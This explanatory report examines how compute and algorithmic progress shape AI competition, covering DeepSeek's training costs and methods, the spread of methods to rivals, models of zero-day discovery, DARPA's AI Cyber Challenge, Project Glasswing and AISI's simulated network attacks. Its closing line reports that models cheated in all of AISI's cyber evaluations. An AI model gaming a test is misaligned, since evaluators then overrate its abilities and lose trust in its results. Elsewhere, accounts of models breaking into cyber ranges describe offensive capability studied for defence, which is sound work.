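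Whether GPT-5 used less compute in total depends on how much OpenAI used for post-training, and public data on this are scarce. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute of Grok 4, a model with similar performance that Elon Musk's company xAI had released a month earlier. If a fivefold saving were repeated every month, it would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year. Ho uses this example to show how misleading a comparison of two models can be, and doubts that the saving reflects real progress in software. The two companies may have made different choices at about the same time.

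Compute was also important to GPT-5's success. SemiAnalysis attributes the gains largely to using more compute for reinforcement learning, so OpenAI was still scaling up, but at a different stage of training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning was worth about ten times as much pretraining compute but substantially raised inference costs, since reasoning models need more compute each time someone uses them.

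## DeepSeek and the spread of methods to rivals with fewer chips

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that it said had cost under $6 million to train and that performed about as well as leading American models. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed in January 2025. The two models seemed to show that a developer with few chips could catch up by copying other people's methods, which should be hard if the largest algorithmic gains depend on scale. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so DeepSeek's success raised doubts about how much a lead in computing power mattered.

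### What V3 and R1 cost

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the standard approximation, its training compute was 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training R1 from V3 took another 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which is about 5% of V3's total.

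These figures cover much less than the cost of developing the models. DeepSeek says it left out its earlier research and its test runs on designs, algorithms and data. The totals also count only chip time, so they omit salaries. R1's figure omits preliminary experiments on a smaller model and the cost of training V3, on which R1 is built. The two budgets are also hard to separate, because V3's post-training used the outputs of an R1-series model.

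Even the final run departed less from earlier trends than it seemed. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. It came out 21 months before V3. If the cost of reaching a given level fell 3-fold a year, matching GPT-4 would have cost about $15 million by the time V3 came out. At 10-fold a year, it would have cost about $2 million. V3's cost lies between these estimates. The comparison is rough, since the cost figures for GPT-4 and V3 may not cover the same things and V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4, but it suggests that ordinary algorithmic progress allowed a follower to train V3 at that cost.

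V3 is also a weak test of chip controls. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market under the first US export rules, which limited how fast chips could exchange data. The H800 had slower links than the H100 sold elsewhere, but it did the arithmetic used in AI training about as fast. DeepSeek had to work around slow communication more than a lack of computing speed.

### Where the efficiency came from

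V3 combined several methods that save computation, memory or time:

- **Mixture of experts.** A router chooses which sub-networks, or experts, process each token. If it favours some experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle, so DeepSeek lowers an expert's score slightly when it is overloaded and raises it when it is underused.
- **Compressed attention.** Attention is the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones, and it needs stored data about all of them. V3 stores a compressed version, which saves memory when the model runs.
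- **Low-precision arithmetic.** Much of the training uses 8-bit numbers, which take less memory than the longer numbers developers had usually used and allow faster calculation.
- **Overlapping work.** The chips calculate while they exchange data, which hides most of the delay from communication.
- **Predicting several tokens.** V3 learns to predict more than just the next token, which improved its scores on most tests.

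Some of these ideas were several years old. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the mixture-of-experts design to GShard, a Google translation system from 2020, and to the Mixtral language model of January 2024. DeepSeek published its own version that same month, almost a year before V3. DeepSeek's additions included the balancing method and what it describes as the first successful use of 8-bit training on such a large model.

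R1's main method was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and each answer's reward is compared with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely. DeepSeek's method does not need the second model, often about as large as the first, that the usual alternative uses to predict rewards. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the first version of R1 improved from 15.6% to 77.9%.

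If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from comparing them. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time. R1's final stage took little compute, but it depended on the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek had used to train V3.

### How far behind DeepSeek was in 2026

DeepSeek's next generation, V4, used both better methods and more compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large model, V4-Pro, that uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That implies about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times V3's training compute. The smaller V4-Flash needed about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than V3, yet in DeepSeek's internal tests its base model beat that of V3.2, a later model in the V3 line, on most benchmarks. These estimates leave out the computation used for attention, which grows with the length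 of the text. With a million tokens of text in context, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation for each new token and 10% of the stored data.

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best models by about 3 to 6 months in reasoning. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested V4-Pro in April 2026 and estimated an overall lag of about 8 months. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* adds that it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed. DeepSeek and CAISI both have a stake in the answer, and their estimates measure different things. DeepSeek's figure covers only reasoning benchmarks, and the company admits that V4-Pro also trails on knowledge and is slightly worse than the best closed models at agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools to take actions.

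V4 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. It roughly matched the other leading open-weight models on agent tasks, so its lag is a fair guide to theirs. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain who researches AI, puts the general lag at only three months and says that frontier capabilities reach consumer hardware within twelve months. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025, it found that the model trailed the leading American ones but noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier.

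With a lag of 3 to 8 months (longer or shorter on particular tasks, such as cyberattacks), a state that wants to lead still has to train its own models, but a small group of attackers can wait for a release and skip the cost of training. Once the parameters are public, the leader's advantage in training compute gives no protection against such a group, although the leader can still run more copies.

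### When better models can protect people

Pilz, Heim and Brown describe an access effect, in which a given capability comes within reach of more actors. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. But the performance effect keeps the largest investors ahead. V3 fits this pattern, since OpenAI had already previewed o1, its first reasoning model, by the time DeepSeek matched GPT-4o.

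The leader can use this lead to protect people. For example, a company with a stronger model might find and fix software flaws before people with weaker models can exploit them. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect this to work best against individuals and small groups, whose models are furthest behind. Well-funded states and companies can train models much closer to the frontier.

The protection weakens at a performance ceiling, a point beyond which improving the model doesn't make it more useful for the task. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further gains have hardly mattered. If a dangerous capability has a similar ceiling, followers eventually match the leader. The leader may still be able to defend itself by running many more copies of its model, but only if more copies improve the defence.

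A lead may also be too small when defence takes far more resources than attack. If blocking an attack takes 100 times the resources needed to launch it, a defender with a tenfold or even thirtyfold lead will still fail. Pilz, Heim and Brown worry most about biology, where a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

Law and time can be obstacles too. A defensive system might need legal authority to access private messages or to act on a network without human approval. If a capability becomes downloadable after eight months but defenders need a year to upgrade the affected systems, those systems remain exposed for four months, however good the leader's models are.

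### What a six-month lead in methods is worth

Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute and invents every new method, efficiency triples every year, and each method reaches the follower after six months. Because of that lag, the leader gets 3^0.5, or about 1.7, times as much from each unit of compute. Its total lead in effective compute is about 17-fold, most of which comes from chips.

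| Yearly growth in efficiency | Lead from methods | Lead from compute | Total lead | Time for the follower to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7 | 10 | 17 | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1.5 years |

The last column assumes that the follower never buys more chips. It needs a tenfold gain in efficiency to make up for the chips it lacks, which takes 2.1 years at the slower rate or one year at the faster, plus six months for the methods to reach it. A lead in methods would match a tenfold lead in compute only if the methods stayed secret for 2.1 years at the slower rate or one year at the faster.

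The example assumes that progress is steady, that followers fully copy every method, and that gains are the same at every scale. Gains that grow with scale would help the leader. If a new method behaves like the transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the leader gets 2.4 times as much benefit from it as a developer with a tenth of the compute, even if that developer adopts it without delay. But followers also invent methods, as DeepSeek did with V3, which reduces the leader's advantage.

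Real followers are 3 to 8 months behind, not years as the table implies. This is partly because they keep buying chips, as V4-Pro's threefold increase in compute shows. The compute gap between the best individual models may also be less than tenfold, whatever the gap between the two sides' total stocks of chips. Followers can also learn from a stronger model's outputs, which the example leaves out.

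### Papers, people, parameters and outputs

Methods spread most visibly through published research. Dotterrer notes that yearly AI submissions to the main open archive of research papers rose from about 12,500 in 2021 to nearly 45,000 in 2025. The transformer and many later methods first appeared in public papers. DeepSeek also published how it trained R1, and within months other Chinese laboratories had built on its work.

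But a count of papers leaves out whatever companies are withholding. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz, Heim and Brown concluded that new methods were increasingly concentrated in the leading companies and spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and staff who changed employers. Large companies can also design their own chips, an advantage they would keep even if a paper leaked.

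R1 is a good example of rediscovery. OpenAI had not published how it trained o1, yet DeepSeek released its own reasoning model about four months after OpenAI's first preview. Knowing that the approach worked may have been a large part of the help DeepSeek needed. Staff movement looks like a less likely explanation. Dotterrer cites an analysis of R1's roughly 200 authors in which nearly all had studied at Chinese universities, and almost half had studied only in China. (This is weak evidence about where they had worked.)

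Anyone who obtains a model's parameters gets its capabilities without having to rediscover the method behind them. When the parameters of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside developers produced improved versions within weeks. A developer that stops publishing papers still can't recall parameters that other people have already copied.

Distillation requires only a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek showed how well it works with its own R1 model by training six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had helped to produce. The smaller models reasoned better than the standard versions of the models DeepSeek started from, without any reinforcement learning of their own. This is attractive to a company with few chips because another developer has already used the large amount of compute needed to search for good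 answers.

In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of also distilling American models. DeepSeek says that V3's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it did not deliberately add outputs from OpenAI's models in the final phase of that training. It acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. Outsiders can't check this account because DeepSeek did not release the training data. Even if the account is true, some of OpenAI's work reached a rival without a leak or a theft, because people had posted chatbot answers online.

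### Can a country stockpile breakthroughs?

Dotterrer argues that the United States cannot count on rivals needing years to copy its discoveries in AI. He compares AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for decades, but only nine countries have built a bomb, because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI methods spread even faster than the physics did, and the chips are commercial products. He concludes that advantage depends on computing power, on engineers who can adapt models to military problems, and on how fast armed forces put new models to use.

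He finds that the United States and China each have advantages in computing power. The United States has over 4,000 data centres to China's roughly 400, and its largest cloud companies spend about five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. China has more than twice the electricity-generating capacity of the United States and is adding capacity fifteen times faster. In December 2025, the White House allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. At the time, eighteen of the world's twenty largest AI clusters mainly used chips of that generation.

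Dotterrer treats this decision as evidence that chip controls are porous and politically short-lived. It is better evidence that they are short-lived than that they are porous, since relaxing a control does not show that it could not work. His argument also contains a tension, because if anyone can get enough chips, computing power does little to separate one country from another, and the contest comes down to talent and adoption.

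The evidence better supports his claim about methods. If the leading companies had many important methods that each stayed secret for two years, followers who relied on copying would be about two years behind for that reason alone. CAISI measured a total lag of eight months. The shorter lag limits how much lasting secrets can be worth, but does not rule them out. A follower can match a model's test scores through distillation without learning how its developer built it, and CAISI compared only models that companies had released. Whitfill's point that the quality of laboratories' software varies also suggests that some laboratories keep useful methods secret.

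Secret methods can also matter even if they soon leak. In the worked example, every method leaks after six months, but the leader keeps its 1.7-fold or 3.2-fold advantage as long as it continues to invent new ones. A country that stopped doing research because discoveries spread anyway would lose this advantage within six months.

Adoption is the hardest of Dotterrer's three factors to test. He points to a US Defense Department order to integrate commercial models within 30 days of release, and to Chinese institutions designed to move civilian technology quickly into military use. Neither shows how fast the armed forces actually adopt AI. But the lag between the leader's models and a rival's is short enough that adoption could decide which army gets a capability first. If a rival's models are eight months behind and its army takes three months to put them into service, the army will have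 a capability eleven months after the leader's companies release it. If the leader's own army takes a year to adopt the same capability, the rival's army will have it first.

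## Searching for software flaws: when more computing helps the attacker

Users of a cipher can stay ahead of faster machines by choosing a longer key, but software has no equivalent defense. A flaw in a program stays open to attack until somebody finds and repairs it, and attackers and defenders can search for flaws with the same tools. When computing gets cheaper, both sides search more. Whether this helps attackers depends on how much both sides have already searched.

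### Two searches of the same program

A zero day is a flaw that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users do not. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear plant, used four zero days in Windows. Garfinkel and Dafoe model how many zero days an attacker can expect to hold when a defender is also searching for them. Their "defender" is everyone who wants the flaws repaired.

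Suppose a program has N flaws and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker spends A and the defender spends D, so they find A and D flaws, up to the limit of N. If the two searches are independent, the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw is (N − D)/N. Multiplying the attacker's finds by this chance gives

expected zero days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

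| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender has missed | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaw, so the attacker can use most of what it finds. As both search more, the defender repairs a growing share of the flaws the attacker finds. The number of flaws the attacker can use peaks when each side has found half of all the flaws. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker up to that point and the defender after it, as in the invasion model.

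The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defensive searching achieves little, because a flaw the defender finds is probably not one that an attacker also knows. In the model, this is true as long as flaws are plentiful. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker still has an average of 9.9 zero days. But the argument fails once the defender has found a large share of the flaws.

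A lead in computing power also matters less against a thorough defender. An attacker with unlimited computing can expect only two zero days if the defender has found eight of the ten flaws, but eight if the defender has found only two.

### Why missiles are different

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of missiles fired at a warship, attackers keep gaining however large the two arsenals become. The attacker fires A missiles and the defender shares D interceptors evenly among them. Each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and each missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. Then

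expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose each interceptor has a 0.8 chance (P) of stopping a missile, and each missile that gets through has a 0.5 chance (Q) of hitting the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors then produce one hit on average, and 100 against 100 produce ten, so the damage grows when both sides grow together. The defender can reduce it by using more interceptors per missile, and 20 interceptors against ten missiles allow only 0.2 hits on average.

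A repaired flaw stays repaired, and the repair protects every copy of the program that receives it, whereas an interceptor stops one missile at most. Drone swarms may fall in between, because a single defensive drone could hover around a target and destroy several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, but far from certain, that enough defensive drones could close off the airspace.

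Software would behave more like the missile case if the number of flaws grew as fast as the effort spent searching for them. Suppose AI coding tools let programmers write ten times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, so the number of flaws, N, rises from 10 to 100. If each side's effort also rises tenfold, from 8 to 80, the attacker holds 16 zero days instead of 1.6. Defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers add them to reach the stage where more searching helps defence.

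### Does a search ever run out of flaws?

In the model, the number of flaws is fixed. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) explores whether flaws could instead be "dense" in the mathematical sense, in which case there would always be another to find. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, AISLE, which sells automated flaw-finding, considers the number finite but thinks searchers are far from finding them all, because each better tool exposes flaws that older tools could not reach. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, still yields flaws after a decade of continuous automated testing.

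If AISLE is right, N is best understood as the number of flaws current methods can find. A new method then gives attackers a fresh opportunity. Suppose it lets both sides find 30 flaws that neither could find before. As they search, the attacker's stock of zero days rises again, peaking at 7.5 when each side has found half of the 30.

It is also doubtful that the number of flaws found rises steadily with effort. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) measured how the returns to computing fall in fuzzing, a common method that gives a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for failures. The study ran two popular fuzzing tools on almost 300 open-source programs, for a total of more than four years of processor time. To find the same flaws twice as fast, a tester needed twice as many machines. But to find each additional flaw in the same time, a tester had to multiply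 the number of machines, so the number needed grew exponentially.

Böhme and Falk calculated that using 512 machines instead of one would cut the average time to find a set of known flaws from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. They rescaled the times from their experiments and assumed that machines share discoveries instantly, so a real network would be somewhat slower. They also consider a hypothetical case in which Google tests its software on 2.5 million machines for a month and fixes the five critical flaws it finds. Under their law, an attacker with 250 million machines and the same tools would then find at most five more critical flaws in a month.

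Software flaws differ greatly in how easily a random input triggers them. Suppose one input in ten triggers the easiest flaw, one in 100 the next, one in 1,000 the one after that, and so on. If both sides test the same number of inputs and the defender repairs everything it finds, the attacker can expect to hold about 0.3 zero days, whether each side tests a million inputs or a trillion. Both sides find nearly all the easy flaws and miss nearly all the hard ones, so only a few in between can become zero days. An attacker with ten times the defender's computing would hold about one zero day, and an attacker with 100 times as much would hold about two.

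On these assumptions, extra computing for both sides favours neither, and a large lead in computing gives little advantage. Better methods can help much more, because a flaw that random inputs would almost never trigger may be obvious to a person or a language model reading the code. Böhme and Falk's results cover random testing, and searches by language models may not follow the same law.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

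DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a competition from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Each could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, and the final lasted about 143 hours. Organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%.

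The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied patches for 11 of them. Submitting a patch took 45 minutes on average.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. DARPA's often-quoted average of $152 per task counts every successful submission, including patches and judgements on bug reports. Dividing the total by the 72 different flaws the teams found gives about $5,000 per flaw, which is still cheap compared with months of expert time. The $5,000 figure includes a lot of duplicated work, since seven teams were searching the same programs.

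The teams spent only 38% of the $945,000 they were allowed, so the size of the budget was not what held most of them back. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the code and records from the final and found that reliability largely decided the ranking. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, and built up most of its lead after the systems in second and third place had stopped working. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. (Several of the study's authors work at Georgia Tech, one of the institutions behind Team Atlanta.)

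Zhang and colleagues also tried simpler tools on the same flaws. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63, and two basic patching programs, both using the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, repaired 31 and 33. These tests were easier than the competition because the fuzzers ran only on the test programs known to reach a flaw, and the patching programs were given an input that triggered it. Zhang and colleagues still estimate that a system applying such basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Language models did help, since the teams found many flaws that fuzzing alone missed, especially in the early rounds.

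The finalists then turned to software in everyday use. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and that DARPA had paid them $830,000 in extra prizes.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic instead gave access to a group of companies that maintain important software, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, under a programme called Project Glasswing (Anthropic, 2026). The programme was meant to give defenders a head start.

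Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The results show how quickly the numbers shrink between a model's report and a repair:

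| Stage by 22 May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Model's estimate of serious flaws | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those assessed | 1,587 (91%) |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 (62%) |
| Serious flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 (14% of those reported) |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported directly, using only the model's estimate of how serious they were. Anthropic expected the scan to yield nearly 3,900 confirmed serious flaws even if the model found nothing more, so the 75 patches covered about 2% of the likely total.

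Patching took two weeks on average, according to Anthropic. The number of patches was low partly because many flaws were still early in the 90 days that finders usually give maintainers before publishing details. Anthropic also thought it had missed some patches that maintainers released without announcing them. But it acknowledged that the need for people to check each report and design the repair was a bottleneck. Some maintainers, already overwhelmed by poor AI-written bug reports, asked Anthropic to slow down.

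Repairs went faster where companies were fixing their own code. Users of Claude Security, a product based on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes plans to shift the programme's support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and deploying patches.

Anthropic's May update gives no cost per flaw. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, which came second in DARPA's competition, told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on Claude tokens and find only unimportant bugs. Trail of Bits offers a cheaper alternative, so this is a competitor's estimate. Even if it is accurate for some customers, it is weak evidence of what finding a serious flaw costs.

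### A stronger model or a better system?

A system for finding software flaws combines a language model with a program, often called a harness, that chooses which code to examine, runs tests and discards false reports. If the system's success depends mostly on the harness, attackers could match Mythos Preview with a model they can download.

AISLE makes this case in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (Fort), which describes tests of eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, on flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Results varied on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. One model gave a complete analysis, while another declared the code sound.

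Fort gave these models the flawed function and some explanation of what it did, rather than whole programs to search. Fort acknowledges that the tests do not show that small models could find the flaws independently. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* raises the same objection and adds that the models received hints about what to look for.

A more serious weakness was that the models often reported flaws in safe code. In a follow-up test, Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD function three times each. Four reported a flaw in at least two of the three runs, and only one was right every time. Errors at this rate would make searching a whole program very laborious. If ten of a program's 20,000 functions are flawed, a model that catches all ten but also flags half of the safe ones produces about 10,000 false alarms. By comparison, 91% of the assessed reports from Mythos Preview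 described real flaws.

*Needles and haystacks*, by the security company Semgrep, tested how the amount of code a model reads at once affects its ability to find a flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight attempts when it had to read the entire file. When it was given individual functions instead, it picked out the right one in seven of eight attempts. A harness can split up a file automatically, so this result supports AISLE's emphasis on the system. But the harness must then handle false reports from every other function, which is where the small models did badly.

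The best evidence for the harness comes from *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), an article on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. It describes a workflow that reproduced Anthropic's publicised findings and discovered new flaws in widely used software. The workflow ran on two commercial models already on sale and on GLM 5.1, an open-weight Chinese model. The new flaws are stronger evidence than the reproduced ones because nobody could have told the system where they were. However, the article is one developer's account of their own system, and GLM 5.1 was not one of the small models in Fort's tests.

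Mozilla's tenfold increase is the best evidence for the model, but it is not a controlled comparison. The two searches covered different versions of Firefox, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. A controlled test would run several models in the same harness, on the same whole programs, with the same budget. Even if Mythos Preview did best, that would not show that training compute was responsible, since new models usually also have better data and training methods.

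The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic agrees that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. With a good harness, an attacker can probably do much of the work using a downloadable model, especially against poorly maintained software. It remains unproven that a small model can search a large program effectively by itself.

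### Slow repairs and old devices

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to write a patch and users have to install it. Suppose defenders complete this in time for only a share *s* of the flaws they find. With equal effort *x* on both sides, the attacker then holds

*x* × (1 − *s* × *x* ÷ N)

If *s* is one half and *N* is ten, the attacker has 1.8, 3.75, 4.8 and 5 zero days at efforts of 2, 5, 8 and 10, counting flaws the defender knows about but has not repaired. The total never falls as effort increases, and more searching starts to favour defence only if defenders repair more than half of what they find before attackers can use it.

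The 14% that maintainers had patched by May 2026 is far below half, but attackers did not necessarily have a comparable model by then. The outcome depends on how much defenders repair before attackers get one. Open-weight models have recently trailed the leading ones by about three to eight months overall, so a two-week repair followed by an automatic update could easily be quick enough, while a repair that waits months for a volunteer might not be.

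Old equipment provides the strongest argument for a lasting attacker advantage. Operators of power, water and medical systems often run customised devices on which patches are hard to test, and some devices cannot be patched at all. For devices that cannot be patched, *s* is zero, so defenders gain nothing from finding a flaw unless they can block access to it another way. Measures such as isolating the device from the internet, keeping detailed logs and requiring a second form of identification from users can help because they do not depend on any single patch.

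The model leaves out an advantage that defenders have when source code is private. A company can search its own source code directly, while outsiders have only the finished program in machine code, which is harder for language models to read. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system to examine the machine code of medical devices. Defenders of open-source software lack this advantage because anyone can read the code. Researchers have not settled whether publishing source code helps attackers or defenders more.

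Developers can also search a program for flaws before they release it. If they find and fix eight of its ten flaws, attackers can find at most the other two, and customers don't have to install patches for the eight. AISLE's system already checks proposed changes to OpenSSL and to curl, a common tool for transferring data. Two-thirds of the scored challenges in DARPA's final also involved changes to a program rather than its entire code. Over time, searching before release could make new software much harder to attack, but it doesn't fix flaws in software already in use.

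CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that there is no single answer, across all of cyber conflict, to whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. It expects defenders to gain more if AI can reliably do the work that now overwhelms them and if they can keep up with new discoveries, but it considers neither condition guaranteed.

For now, the balance between attackers and defenders probably depends more on who maintains the software than on how much computing either side has. Mozilla could repair 271 flaws in one release because it controls Firefox's code. By contrast, Theori, which came third in DARPA's competition, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure to search for flaws. Some operators thought their own security staff were enough, and others wanted help but could not get permission to accept it.

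## Simulated network attacks: newer models against larger computing budgets

An intruder who has found a flaw in an organisation's network still has to exploit it, steal passwords and move from machine to machine, which can take a skilled person days. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how much of this work language models can do by themselves. AISI has varied both the model and the number of tokens each model may use, so its results allow a rough comparison of the gains from a newer model and from a larger computing budget.

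### Short tasks and a simulated network

AISI's first kind of test is a suite of 96 short tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system, usually to retrieve hidden text. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually need an expert with ten years' experience. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest. The longest task would take a person about 12 hours.

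From these times AISI calculates a model's 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. AISI runs the model several times on each task, fits a curve of how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 80%. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The horizon is an inexact guide to any single task, because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard.

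The second kind of test is a simulated company network, or cyber range. The best known, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four connected subnetworks. The model starts with access to the network but no passwords, and must complete 32 linked steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

### Progress from one model to the next

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research nonprofit that measures time horizons on software engineering tasks.

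Two models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above this trend. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the network, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 and also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. By summer, four publicly released closed models had solved The Last Ones, the best in 7 of 10 attempts.

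AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 11 of 11 and 12 of 12.

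### What the simulations leave out

The Last Ones has no security staff or defensive software to stop an intruder, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

Zero Energy removes some of these objections. It runs automated protection on its machines, and the models had to do original research to get past its controls. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways it was still easier than a real target. Nobody was watching for intruders, one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the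 network's external machines. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not get the same help.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

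AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some successes may overstate the skill a task was meant to measure.

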